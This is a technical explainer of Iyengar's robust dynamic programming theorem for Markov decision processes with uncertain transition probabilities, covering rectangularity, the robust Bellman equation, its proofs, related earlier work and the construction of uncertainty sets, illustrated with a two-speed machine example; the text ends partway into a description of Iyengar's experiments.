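# Iyengar's robust dynamic programming theorem for Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions

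## What problem does robust dynamic programming address?

Robust dynamic programming is a method for planning a sequence of decisions when the planner has only rough knowledge of the probabilities of what happens next. Ordinary dynamic programming treats those probabilities as exact and computes the plan with the highest expected reward. The robust version starts from a set of candidate probabilities and looks for the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst case the set allows. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Garud Iyengar (2002) proved that a calculation very close to the ordinary one finds this plan if the candidate probabilities can vary independently of one another.

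### Markov decision processes

The setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the system is in some state s, the decision maker picks an action a, and the system moves randomly to a next state s', yielding a reward r(s,a,s'). The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Such models date to the late 1940s and the 1950s, when operations researchers used them for problems such as managing inventories over time, according to the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026).

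Such problems are hard because an action with a good immediate reward may lead to a state from which little further reward is available. The usual approach to weighing the present against the future is to add up all rewards after multiplying each by a discount factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With λ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later and as 8.1 after two steps. 1 − λ can also be read as the chance that the process stops after any given step.

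A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it can depend on the entire history and can choose actions at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. Policies with both properties are by far the easiest to use. In Grand-Clément's health care example, the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, and a doctor would struggle to explain why a treatment was chosen at random.

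The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted reward that the best policy collects from there onwards. When the decision maker knows the transition probabilities p(s'|s,a), these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s'|s,a) [ r(s,a,s') + λV(s') ], with the sum running over all next states s'.

The value of a state is the maximum, over all actions, of the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The equation reduces an endless sequence of decisions to one comparison of actions in each state. It has exactly one solution, and choosing a maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

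### A machine with two speeds

In a simple example, a machine is either running or has failed permanently. A failed machine earns nothing, so its value is 0. While the machine runs, its operator chooses a speed at each step. Running fast earns 10 per step, with an estimated failure probability of 0.1. Running slow earns 8 per step, with a failure probability known to be 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

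Suppose the operator always picks the same speed, which earns r per step and has failure probability f. The machine earns r now, and with probability 1 − f it is still running at the next step, where it is worth V again, scaled down by 0.9. So V = r + 0.9(1 − f)V, which gives

V = r / (1 − 0.9(1 − f)).

For fast running this comes to 10/0.19 = 52.6, and for slow running to 8/0.19 = 42.1. The Bellman equation shows that switching between speeds does not help. If the running state is worth 52.6, one slow step followed by fast running is worth 8 + 0.81 × 52.6 = 50.6, which is less. Running fast is therefore the optimal policy in ordinary dynamic programming. This result assumes the nominal model, the single set of transition probabilities that the planner has estimated from data and treats as true.

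But suppose the operator has only limited records of fast running, and they are consistent with any failure probability from 0.05 to 0.3. At 0.3, the fast policy is worth 10/0.37 = 27.0, about half the value predicted by the nominal model and far below the 42.1 from running slowly. The loss is so large because the error affects every step. Raising the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the machine's average life from ten steps to just over three. Running fast is better only if the failure probability is below about 0.153, so the nominal policy is the wrong choice over more than half of the plausible range.

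In larger problems the effect is harder to predict, because the values depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way. A policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may do badly under probabilities quite close to them. For example, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, modelled the route of a single aircraft past possible storms as an MDP, with new weather information every 15 minutes. The best route was very sensitive to the storm probabilities, and the forecasts behind those probabilities were poor. Their false alarm rate was 0.75, while the US aviation authority wanted at most 0.20, and their detection probability was 0.28, while it wanted at least 0.80.

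### Maximising the worst case

According to Iyengar, the practice of the time was to ignore such errors and optimise as if the estimate were the truth. His remedy attaches to every state s and action a an uncertainty set P(s,a), which contains all the next-state distributions that the planner considers possible. (Iyengar himself speaks of "ambiguity", since decision analysts keep the word "uncertainty" for chance with known probabilities.) A policy then has a whole range of expected rewards, one for each way of picking distributions from the sets. Iyengar defines the value of the policy as the lowest of these, and the aim is to make that lowest figure as high as possible:

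max over policies π of min over P of E[ Σ λ^t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

where P ranges over the transition probabilities that the sets allow. One can picture this as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the distributions that hurt it most.

For the machine, the uncertainty set for fast running contains every failure probability from 0.05 to 0.3, and the set for slow running contains only 0.1. Fast running then guarantees 27.0 and slow running guarantees 42.1, so the robust choice is slow. But if the estimate of 0.1 was right, the operator gives up 10.5 by running slowly, a fifth of what fast running would have earned.

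The criterion comes from economics. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms under which a person acts as if maximising the minimum expected utility over a set of probability distributions. Most are familiar requirements of rational choice, such as transitivity, but they weaken the usual independence axiom. That axiom requires someone who prefers f to g to still prefer f after both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same outcome whatever happens. Preferences that satisfy their axioms correspond to a convex set of distributions, and they determine that set uniquely unless the person is indifferent between everything. The max-min rule therefore has the same kind of foundation as expected utility, although the axioms don't determine which set an engineer should use.

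One objection to the max-min rule is that it ignores which members of the set are more likely. In the machine example, a failure probability of 0.3 determines the decision even if the operator thinks that value is barely credible. The Bayesian alternative is to put a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities and average over it. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, object that this requires perfect knowledge of the whole distribution, which makes it difficult to apply in practice. The max-min rule needs only the set. If a procedure for building sets from data captures the true probabilities 95 per cent of the time, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case value over the set with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This guarantee is useful only if the set is reasonably tight, so much of the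 later work concerns how to choose the set.

### What existed before

Planning with uncertain transition probabilities had been studied long before 2002. Silver (1963) wrote an MIT technical report on it, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Grand-Clément names Satia and Lave (1973), *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, as the first paper on the worst-case version. Satia and Lave treated discounted problems with finitely many states, both in a Bayesian form and as a game. For the game, they adapted policy iteration, which alternates between valuing a policy and improving it, to both the worst case and the best case, in which the unknown probabilities are as favourable as possible.

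Iyengar acknowledges that much of his infinite-horizon theory appears in some form in Satia and Lave's work. He criticizes them for confining the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities, without discussing how to construct it. He also notes that they do not explicitly prove that the solution of their equation is the best achievable guarantee, or show that their procedure for valuing a fixed policy converges.

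*Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) also uses a finite number of linear inequalities for each state and action, and it develops new numerical methods for the max-min problem. Iyengar again objects that the work doesn't explain how to construct the sets. The objection fits a little less well here, because White and Eldeib recommend their inequalities as suited to statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood, but they don't give a procedure for turning data and a chosen confidence level into a set. Iyengar adds that with polytopes the robust problem takes at least an order of magnitude more computation than the ordinary one.

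Of the earlier papers, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider's *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (2001) is the closest in time to Iyengar's. They showed that finding the best policy against the worst model is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely to exist, but that the problem becomes tractable when the uncertainty set is convex. Iyengar counts their work among the polytope models. He notes that they restrict the decision maker to stationary policies and touch on whether the adversary may change the probabilities over time.

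His main objection to all three papers is that none examines how the adversary's choices at different states and times relate to one another. This matters because convexity alone does not make the problem easy. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that computing the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard over a convex set. The proof uses a set whose constraints link the transitions out of different states, which turns the adversary's problem into finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. The earlier papers avoided this difficulty because their sets let the adversary choose separately for each state and action. Satia and Lave had in effect made the assumption on which Iyengar's theorem rests, without identifying it as one.

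Iyengar found the missing idea in the work of two economists, Epstein and Schneider, which he knew from a 2001 report. Their paper *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003) extended the Gilboa–Schmeidler criterion to decisions over time. Its central axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires that a plan that looks best today still look best when the time comes to carry it out. Worst-case reasoning can easily violate this, since the distribution that is worst for the whole plan need not be worst for the part that remains tomorrow. Epstein and Schneider showed that the axiom leads to sets of distributions with a particular shape, which they called rectangular. In an MDP, rectangularity means that the choice of a distribution for one state, action and time never restricts the choice for another. Iyengar adopted both the term and the structure. He found the economists' work lacking on the practical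 side, since they were concerned with justifying sets of priors and offered no way to select a set or to solve the resulting planning problem efficiently.

### The parallel work of Nilim and El Ghaoui

While preparing his paper for publication, Iyengar learned of a 2002 Berkeley technical report by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, who had come to the same problem through aircraft routing. He credits them as the first to build uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions and to show that one can solve the resulting problem efficiently, and he describes his own results on this as independent but not new. He is much more critical of their theory, writing that their robust version of the Bellman equation agrees with his own only if the uncertainty sets are convex. He also objects that they do not prove that any policy attains the value the equation gives, and that they overlook rectangularity.

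Whether or not this criticism is fair to the 2002 report, it does not apply to what Nilim and El Ghaoui later published. Their 2003 NIPS conference paper states the recursion as a theorem and cites a longer report from January 2004 for the proof. The paper covers finite sets of scenarios, which are not convex. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, again allow nonconvex sets and derive the recursion from what they call perfect duality, meaning that the value of the game is the same whether the decision maker or the adversary commits first. Iyengar revised his report in May 2004, when the longer Berkeley report already existed, but he discusses only the 2002 report.

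The complaint about rectangularity has more merit, at least against the conference paper, in which Nilim and El Ghaoui explicitly let the adversary make a new choice at every time and for every action. But their recursion also treats the transitions out of each state separately, and they never state in that paper that this requires independence across states. If one unknown number governed the transitions out of two states, the recursion could assign it two different values at once and so overstate the worst case.

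Iyengar's report and the first Berkeley report, by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both date from 2002, Iyengar's from December. His article appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in May 2005, and theirs in *Operations Research* that September. In the article's abstract, Iyengar attributes the techniques for constructing the sets to Nilim and El Ghaoui, whereas in his report's abstract he had presented them without naming anyone. Grand-Clément credits the model in its present form to both papers, which seems right, since Nilim and El Ghaoui were first with the statistical sets and Iyengar made the independence assumption explicit and built the theory around it.

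## What does Iyengar's theorem say, and why is it true?

The max-min problem ranges over every policy, including those that randomise and use the whole history, and over every way of picking distributions from the uncertainty sets. Nobody could search all of these directly. Iyengar's theorem replaces the search with a calculation that compares actions one state at a time. Iyengar proves the theorem first for a fixed number of steps and then for discounted problems that never end.

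### The model and the rectangularity assumption

In the finite-horizon version, the decision maker acts at times t = 0, 1, ..., N − 1. The sets of states and actions can be finite or countably infinite. Each combination of time t, state s and action a has an uncertainty set P_t(s,a) and a reward r_t(s,a,s'), where s' is the next state. The final state s gives a reward r_N(s). The history h_t lists all states and actions up to the current state s_t. A policy π consists of decision rules d_0, ..., d_{N−1}, where d_t maps h_t to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

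Let T(d_t) be the set of choices open to the adversary at time t under rule d_t. One element of T(d_t) specifies a distribution from P_t(s_t,a) for every history and every action that the rule may select there. Let T(π) be the set of probability distributions over complete histories that the planner considers possible under π. Rectangularity is the assumption that this set is a product over time steps:

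T(π) = T(d_0) × T(d_1) × ... × T(d_{N−1}).

The adversary can therefore combine any choice at time 0 with any choices at later times. The name "rectangularity" fits because the range of the vertical coordinate in a rectangle is the same at every horizontal position, whereas in a disc it narrows towards the sides.

Under a single probability distribution, one can compute the expected total reward in stages by taking the expectation over the last step given everything before it, then over the step before that, and so on back to the start. With a set of distributions, one can take the worst case separately at each stage. The result is never higher than the worst-case expected total reward over the set, but it may be lower, because the separate minimisations may use pieces of different distributions that no single member of the set combines. Shapiro's *Rectangular sets of probability measures*,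 which uses costs and therefore maxima, defines a set as rectangular if the two values agree for all the objective functions under consideration.

Under this definition, Iyengar's product is only one way to get the agreement. In one of Shapiro's examples, the planner knows only the range and mean of each of several independent quantities. The set of distributions that fit this information is rectangular if the cost is convex, because the worst distribution then puts all its weight on the two ends of the range, regardless of what happened earlier. The set is not rectangular for costs in general.

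### The proof for a fixed number of steps

Let V_n(h) be the best worst-case expected reward from time n onwards after history h. Iyengar's Theorem 1 is the robust Bellman equation in its finite form. At the end, V_N(h) = r_N(s_N). Before that,

V_n(h) = max over a of min over p in P_n(s_n,a) of E_p[ r_n(s_n,a,s') + V_{n+1}(h,a,s') ],

where (h,a,s') is the history lengthened by one step. Here max and min also cover bounds that one can approach but never reach, a distinction that matters later for the existence of optimal policies.

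The proof begins with a fixed policy π, whose own worst-case reward from time n is V_n^π(h). By rectangularity, the adversary's choice splits into a distribution p for the present step and a plan Q for all later steps. Q has no effect on the present reward, and the adversary can pick it separately for every history that might come next. The minimum over Q therefore moves inside the expectation over the next state:

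min over (p,Q) of E[present + later] = min over p of E_p[ present + min over Q of E_Q[later] ].

The inner minimum equals V_{n+1}^π. Without the product structure, the choice of p could restrict the choice of Q, and the right-hand side could then be smaller than the left.

The remaining step is to optimize over policies. No continuation of π can have a worst case better than V_{n+1}, so replacing V_{n+1}^π by V_{n+1} gives an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee. To prove the matching lower bound, we choose any ε > 0 and, after every possible history, a continuation whose worst case is within ε of V_{n+1}. The decision maker can attach these continuations to any present decision, and the resulting policy falls short of the upper bound by at most ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two bounds are equal.

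So far the present decision may still be random. Suppose the decision maker picks action a with probability q(a), and let m(a) be the worst-case expectation after action a. The adversary chooses a distribution for each action separately, so it can minimize each term of the sum independently, and the overall worst-case expectation is Σ q(a) m(a). This is an average of the numbers m(a), so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the decision maker does at least as well by taking the best single action. The argument depends on the adversary's choices being independent across actions. If its choices for two actions were linked, mixing them might give a better worst case than either action alone.

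Theorem 2 shows by backward induction that V_n depends on the history only through the current state, s_n. The final reward depends only on the final state. If V_{n+1} depends only on the state at time n + 1, then everything on the right-hand side of the equation depends on the history only through s_n, so V_n does too. It is therefore enough to consider deterministic policies that depend only on the time and the current state.

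The machine example shows how the best action can still depend on the number of steps left. Suppose the machine has three steps to run, with the discount factor of 0.9 built into the rewards. A failure at the last step loses no future reward, so fast running is best there and the value is 10. With two steps left, fast running guarantees 10 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 16.3 and slow running guarantees 8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 16.1, so fast running is still best. With three steps left, fast running guarantees 10 + 0.63 × 16.3 = 20.3, but slow running guarantees 8 + 0.81 × 16.3 = 21.2. The best robust plan is therefore to run slowly once and then fast twice.

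The theorem no longer applies after a small change to this example. Suppose the engineers learn that the failure probability of fast running can exceed 0.1 at only one of the three steps, though they don't know which. Each step on its own still has the range from 0.05 to 0.3, so the recursion gives the same answer as before. But the adversary can no longer use 0.3 twice. Against a plan of running fast at every step, its best choice is now 0.3 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, which leaves 10 + 0.63 × (10 + 0.81 × 10) = 21.4. The recursion's plan gives only 21.2, so its speed for the first step is wrong.

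### The proof for discounted problems without an end

For the infinite horizon, Iyengar assumes that the rewards are bounded and that the rewards and the sets P(s,a) don't change with time. The adversary may still choose a new distribution at every visit to the same state and action. By Theorem 4, the counterpart of Theorem 2, deterministic policies that use only the time and the current state guarantee as much as any others. Iyengar doesn't write out a proof, but refers to extensions of three results in Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs.

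There is no last step from which to work backwards, so the argument needs a different starting point. The robust Bellman operator L takes any bounded function V on the states and returns a new function:

(LV)(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of E_p[ r(s,a,s') + λV(s') ].

The robust Bellman equation is V = LV. Let ‖U − V‖ be the largest gap between U(s) and V(s) over all states. Iyengar's Theorem 5 begins with the claim that L shrinks this distance by at least the factor λ:

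‖LU − LV‖ ≤ λ‖U − V‖.

To prove it, take a state where LU is at least as large as LV. Choose an action a that is within ε of the best for U, and then a distribution p in P(s,a) that is within ε of the worst for V. Since p may not be the worst distribution for U, LU(s) is at most E_p[r + λU] + ε. Since a may not be the best action for V, LV(s) is at least E_p[r + λV] − ε. Subtracting cancels the rewards and leaves

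LU(s) − LV(s) ≤ λE_p[U − V] + 2ε ≤ λ‖U − V‖ + 2ε.

The same argument with U and V exchanged covers the other states, and ε can shrink to zero.

Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that L has exactly one fixed point. It cannot have two different ones, because the distance between them would be at most λ times itself, and so zero. Repeatedly applying L to any starting function gives a sequence that converges to the fixed point, and value iteration relies on this convergence.

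None of this uses rectangularity. Grand-Clément proves the contraction for any compact uncertainty set and points out that the assumption matters only for interpreting the fixed point. If the set links different states, the robust Bellman equation still has a unique solution, but that solution may not be the value of the original problem.

To see where the assumption enters, let V be the fixed point and π any deterministic policy that uses only the time and the current state. The action that π takes can be no better than the maximising one, so V(s) is at least the worst-case expectation of one reward plus λV at the next state. Applying the same inequality to V at that next state, and repeating this n times, gives

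V(s) ≥ [worst cases taken stage by stage] of E[ n discounted rewards + λ^n V(s_n) ].

Rectangularity lets us combine the worst cases at each stage into a single worst case over the whole sequence. As n grows, the last term and the total discounted reward after time n go to zero, because λ^n does, so V(s) is at least the robust value of π.

In the other direction, a policy can follow a fixed rule that picks, in each state, an action within ε of the maximum in the equation. Each step loses at most ε, so the total discounted loss is at most ε + λε + λ²ε + ... = ε/(1 − λ). The policy therefore guarantees at least V(s) − ε/(1 − λ). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, V is the highest robust value that policies can approach.

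This second half holds even without rectangularity, because the true worst case can't be lower than the stage-by-stage one. A planner who wrongly assumes independence still gets a policy that guarantees at least V, provided each set P(s,a) contains every distribution possible there. But another policy may guarantee more, as fast running did in the altered three-step problem.

Corollary 2 draws two conclusions. The robust value function is the only solution of

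V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of E_p[ r(s,a,s') + λV(s') ],

and for every ε > 0 some stationary deterministic policy comes within ε of it in all states. The worst-case value of a given stationary deterministic policy solves the same equation with the maximum removed and the policy's own action in its place.

Iyengar derives both conclusions from a version of Theorem 5 that covers any set D of permitted decision rules. That version, as stated in the 2004 revision of his report, is too general, because the proof requires one rule in D that is nearly best in every state at once. Such a rule may not exist if D links the actions in different states. The problem does not arise in the two cases he needs, a single rule and the set of all rules.

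### Solving the machine example

For the running machine, with worst-case failure probabilities of 0.3 at the fast speed and 0.1 at the slow one, the robust Bellman equation becomes

V = max(10 + 0.63V, 8 + 0.81V).

V must be one of the guarantees already found for the two fixed speeds, 27.0 for fast and 42.1 for slow. The smaller value is not a solution, because one slow step would then be worth 8 + 0.81 × 27.0 = 29.9, which is more than 27.0. The larger value is a solution, because one fast step would then be worth only 10 + 0.63 × 42.1 = 36.5. The robust value is therefore 42.1, and the robust policy is to run slowly at every step.

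Choosing between the speeds at random doesn't improve the guarantee. An operator who tosses a fair coin at each step earns 9 on average and, in the worst case, keeps the machine running with probability 0.8, which guarantees 9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 32.1. By the theorem, more complicated policies, such as running fast for a while and slowing down later, can't improve the guarantee either. The robust policy earns 10.5 less than the nominal policy if the estimate of 0.1 for fast running was right, and 15.1 more in the worst case.

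### When optimal policies and worst cases exist

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. For example, if action k gives a reward of 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., every action is worse than the next, and a policy can only come close to the optimum. Corollary 2 therefore guarantees a stationary policy within ε of the robust value for any ε > 0, but not an optimal policy. If each state has finitely many actions, some action attains the maximum, and the proof works with ε = 0. Choosing a maximising action in every state then gives a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

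The uncertainty sets need not be convex. The proof never requires a mixture of two distributions in a set to belong to that set, so a short list of distributions for each state and action is enough. Satia and Lave assumed convexity for their version of the result, but Iyengar observes that their proof doesn't need it either. Adding all the mixtures to a set would not change the worst-case value, because an expectation is linear in the distribution, so a mixture is never worse than the worst distribution in it.

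With finitely many states, the adversary is sure to have a worst distribution to choose if the sets of allowed distributions are compact, which here means that they contain their own boundaries. If the failure probability of fast running could take any value from 0.05 up to but not including 0.3, the adversary could push the value of fast running arbitrarily close to 27.0 but never reach it. The robust value and the robust policy would still be the same as if 0.3 were included.

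### Does it matter who moves first?

Under rectangularity, the adversary gains nothing from seeing the policy before choosing the transition distributions. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions and the sets of possible transition distributions are compact. For each state and action, let p*(s,a) be a distribution in the corresponding set that minimises the expectation of r + λV(s'), where V is the robust value. Rectangularity allows the adversary to make all these choices together. If p* were the true model, V would satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy of any kind could earn more than V, even if the adversary announced p* in advance.

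Grand-Clément says that this may seem surprising, since such results usually depend on convexity. He adds that p* needn't be the worst model for every policy, because p* depends on the particular function V. In the machine example, the probability of failure when running fast is 0.3 under p*, and an operator who knew this would still run the machine slowly and earn 42.1.

In finite problems, the value also doesn't depend on how much either side can remember, as *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) proves. The decision maker and the adversary may each respond to the whole history, to the time and the current state, or to the current state alone. The robust Bellman equation gives the value in all nine combinations, even when the uncertainty sets aren't convex.

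Their result also closes a possible gap in Iyengar's argument. Moving the minimum inside the expectation requires an adversary that can react to the history, because the worst transitions for a history-dependent policy may differ from one history to another. Wang and colleagues classify Iyengar's adversary as one that reacts only to the time, state and action. If so, the step can fail for an individual policy, but the best achievable guarantee is the same under either kind of adversary.

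### The optimistic version

Iyengar obtains best-case versions of all these results by replacing the minimum over distributions with a maximum. The equation then gives the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve if the unknown probabilities were as favourable as the sets allow. For the machine, the most favourable failure probability of fast running is 0.05, and the equation becomes V = max(10 + 0.855V, 8 + 0.81V). Its solution is 10/0.145 = 69.0, achieved by running fast at every step. Fast running is therefore worth between 27.0 and 69.0, depending on the true probabilities, while slow running is worth 42.1 in every case.

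## How are robust policies computed, and how are the uncertainty sets built?

Iyengar adapts the two standard iterative methods of dynamic programming, value iteration and policy iteration. Both repeatedly compute the worst distribution in an uncertainty set for a given list of next-state values. The shape of the set determines how hard this is, so the sets have to keep the computation tractable as well as fit the data.

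### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any guess V and repeatedly replaces V by LV, where L is the robust Bellman operator. The values converge to the robust value because L is a contraction. The method stops when two successive functions differ by less than (1 − λ)ε/(4λ) in every state. Each further change would be at most λ times the one before, so all the remaining changes would add up to at most λ/(1 − λ) times the last computed change, which is less than ε/4.

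For the machine, the first three updates from V = 0 give 10, 16.3 and 21.2. These are the values of the three-step problem, because starting from zero assumes that the process ends after the last step. From the third update on, running slowly is better, and each update multiplies the remaining error by 0.81. With ε = 1, the method stops after 28 updates at 42.0, about 0.1 below the robust value. By a general bound in Grand-Clément's notes, reaching an accuracy of ε/4 here takes at most 60 updates. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, but it grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − λ), so problems with λ close to 1 take much longer.

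A policy that takes the maximising action for the final values comes within ε/2 of the best guarantee. The 2004 revision of Iyengar's report also allows actions that fall short of the maximum by up to ε/2, and states that the policy is still within ε of optimal. This allowance is too large, because the shortfall can recur at every step and add up to ε/(2(1 − λ)), or 5ε when λ = 0.9. An allowance of (1 − λ)ε/2 would give the stated accuracy.

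### Robust policy iteration

Policy iteration computes the worst-case value of a policy in each state, uses those values to pick the best action in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. If the initial policy is to run fast, its worst-case value is 27.0. Running slowly for one step and fast after that is worth 29.9, so the policy changes to running slowly. The new policy's worst-case value is 42.1. No action improves on that, so the method stops.

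In an ordinary MDP, evaluating a policy means solving a system of linear equations. In the robust version the worst distributions depend on the values, which are themselves unknown. For a policy that takes action d(s) in state s, Iyengar writes the evaluation as an optimization problem:

maximise Σ V(s) subject to V(s) ≤ E_p[r(s,d(s),s') + λV(s')] for every state s and every p in P(s,d(s)).

Each distribution p contributes one linear inequality. There may be infinitely many inequalities, but the region that satisfies them all is convex. For fast running, V must satisfy V ≤ 10 + 0.9(1 − f)V for every failure probability f from 0.05 to 0.3. The strictest inequality is at f = 0.3, which gives V ≤ 27.0.

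Satia and Lave instead fixed a distribution in each state, solved the linear equations for the values, replaced each distribution with the worst one for those values, and repeated. Iyengar found the convergence of this method unproved, but it does converge. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an MDP in which it chooses distributions as actions, and Satia and Lave's method is policy iteration for that MDP. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that every round reduces the error by at least the factor λ.

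Iyengar considers exact evaluation too expensive for most practical applications. The usual substitute is a limited number of value-iteration steps.

### The relative-entropy set

Both methods must solve the same inner problem for every state and action:

minimise Σ p(s')v(s') over p in P(s,a), where v(s') = r(s,a,s') + λV(s').

With a single known distribution this is just a sum over the |S| states. With a set, the effort depends on its shape.

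Iyengar's main choice is the set that Nilim and El Ghaoui had introduced before him. Suppose the records contain n uses of action a in state s, and let q(s') be the fraction of them that led to s'. The set contains every distribution p with

D(p||q) = Σ p(s') log(p(s')/q(s')) ≤ t.

D is the relative entropy, which is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q. If p is the true distribution and n is large, 2nD(p||q) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. Let F be its distribution function. Setting t = F⁻¹(ω)/(2n) gives a set that contains the true distribution with probability about ω. Quadrupling the data divides t by four and roughly halves the range of each probability.

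The inner problem has |S| unknowns, but Lagrangian duality reduces it to one. Attach a price β > 0 to relative entropy and minimise

Σ p(s')v(s') + β(D(p||q) − t)

over all distributions p. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(s') to zero shows that the minimising p(s') is proportional to q(s') exp(−v(s')/β). Substituting this back gives

−βt − β log E_q[exp(−v/β)].

For any p in the set, the added term is zero or negative, so this number can't exceed the worst-case expectation. Since the problem is convex and q lies strictly inside the set, the best of these lower bounds is exact:

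min over p of E_p[v] = max over β ≥ 0 of { −βt − β log E_q[exp(−v/β)] },

where the value at β = 0 is the limit as β shrinks to zero. The worst distribution takes the estimate q and shifts weight towards outcomes with low values. A large β shifts it slightly, and a β near zero puts almost all of it on the worst outcome.

The function of β is concave, so bisection can find its maximum. Each step checks the sign of the slope at the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that contains the maximum. Each check takes time proportional to |S|, and the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. For the machine, with the value for t worked out below and the running state worth 42.1, Iyengar's formula gives 17 halvings for an accuracy of 0.01.

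### Two simpler sets

The chi-square set contains the distributions with Σ (p(s') − q(s'))²/q(s') ≤ t. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, this sum is never smaller than D(p||q), so the set lies inside the relative-entropy set. As long as no probability would have to become negative, the worst-case expectation has a simple form,

E_q[v] − √(t Var_q[v]),

which is the nominal mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Otherwise some of the best outcomes get probability zero. Iyengar finds them by sorting the outcomes by value, which takes O(|S| log|S|) time. Nilim and El Ghaoui had solved only a version that allows negative probabilities.

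This chi-square set protects the planner against fewer distributions than the relative-entropy set, so it is less conservative, although Iyengar calls it a conservative approximation. Close to q, relative entropy is about half the chi-square sum, so using the same t for both makes the chi-square set too small. For large n and ω = 0.95, it contains the true distribution about 83 per cent of the time with two possible next states, and about half the time with ten. Doubling t for the chi-square set corrects this.

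The L1 set limits the total absolute change Σ |p(s') − q(s')|. By a standard inequality, D(p||q) is at least half the square of this total when the logarithms are natural. An L1 set of radius √(2t) therefore contains the whole relative-entropy set and protects against more transition distributions.

When the uncertainty set is an L1 ball around the estimated distribution, the worst distribution can be found without duality. Any probability added to some outcomes must be taken from others, so the adversary can move at most half the radius. It takes this amount from the best outcome, then from the next best if the first runs out, and gives it all to the worst. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 10 and have estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With a radius of 0.8, the adversary can move 0.4. It takes 0.3 from the best outcome and 0.1 from the middle one, and the expectation falls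 from 5.5 to 2. Sorting the outcomes by value takes O(|S| log|S|) time.

The 2004 revision of Iyengar's report gives the radius as √(2 ln(2) t). This uses the constant for base-2 logarithms, but t is measured with natural logarithms, so the radius is too small to guarantee that the L1 set contains the relative-entropy set. The closing formula for the solution also omits the factor of one half.

Iyengar advises against sets that bound the largest change in any single probability, known as L∞ sets, because he sees no basis for them in statistical theory and so no good way to choose their size. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* that such bounds are easy to interpret and arise naturally when one estimates probabilities from samples.

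### The machine with real records

Suppose the operator has records of 50 fast steps, 5 of which ended in failure. Then q puts 0.1 on failure. With two possible next states there is one degree of freedom, and the chi-square distribution has its 95 per cent point at 3.84, so t = 3.84/100 = 0.0384. The three sets give the following results:

| Set | Worst failure probability | Guaranteed value of fast running |
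|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.159 | 41.2 |
| Relative entropy | 0.192 | 36.6 |
| L1 | 0.239 | 31.8 |

Slow running guarantees 42.1, so it is the robust choice under all three sets, though only narrowly under the chi-square set. With the relative-entropy set, fast running becomes the robust choice if the operator accepts a confidence level below about 76 per cent, or if the level stays at 95 per cent but the records cover more than about 140 steps with the same failure rate.

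### What the confidence level guarantees

The robust value is guaranteed only if every set contains its true distribution. Iyengar describes ω as the level of confidence in the policy, but his construction applies it to each state-action pair separately. With ten pairs, independent data and ω = 0.95, all ten sets contain their true distributions only about 60 per cent of the time.

A simple correction is to divide the permitted error equally among the pairs. For an overall confidence of ω with m pairs, the planner builds each set at the level 1 − (1 − ω)/m. In a problem with 500 states and 10 actions in each, an overall level of 95 per cent requires 99.999 per cent for each pair. If all 500 states are possible next states, raising the level for each pair from 95 to 99.999 per cent increases t by only about 17 per cent, because a chi-square distribution with that many degrees of freedom is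 narrow compared with its mean.

The guarantee is also only approximate, because it rests on a large-sample result, and the approximation fails badly for events absent from the records. If none of the 50 fast steps had ended in failure, q would put zero probability on failure, and D(p||q) would be infinite for any p that allows it. The relative-entropy set would then contain only q, and the robust policy would be computed as if fast running never caused failure. Yet a machine with a failure probability of 0.05 per fast step has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 of them. The chi-square set has the same defect, but the L1 set would still allow a failure probability of up to 0.139.

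### Iyengar's experiments

Iyengar's first experiments used random stopping problems, with 100 or 200 states and a limit of 10 or 20 steps. In each state, the decision maker either stops and collects a reward or incurs a cost and continues. Iyengar estimated the transition probabilities from a simulated path of 100|S|² steps, where |S| is the number of states (a million steps for the 100-state problems), and built relative-entropy uncertainty sets around the estimates.

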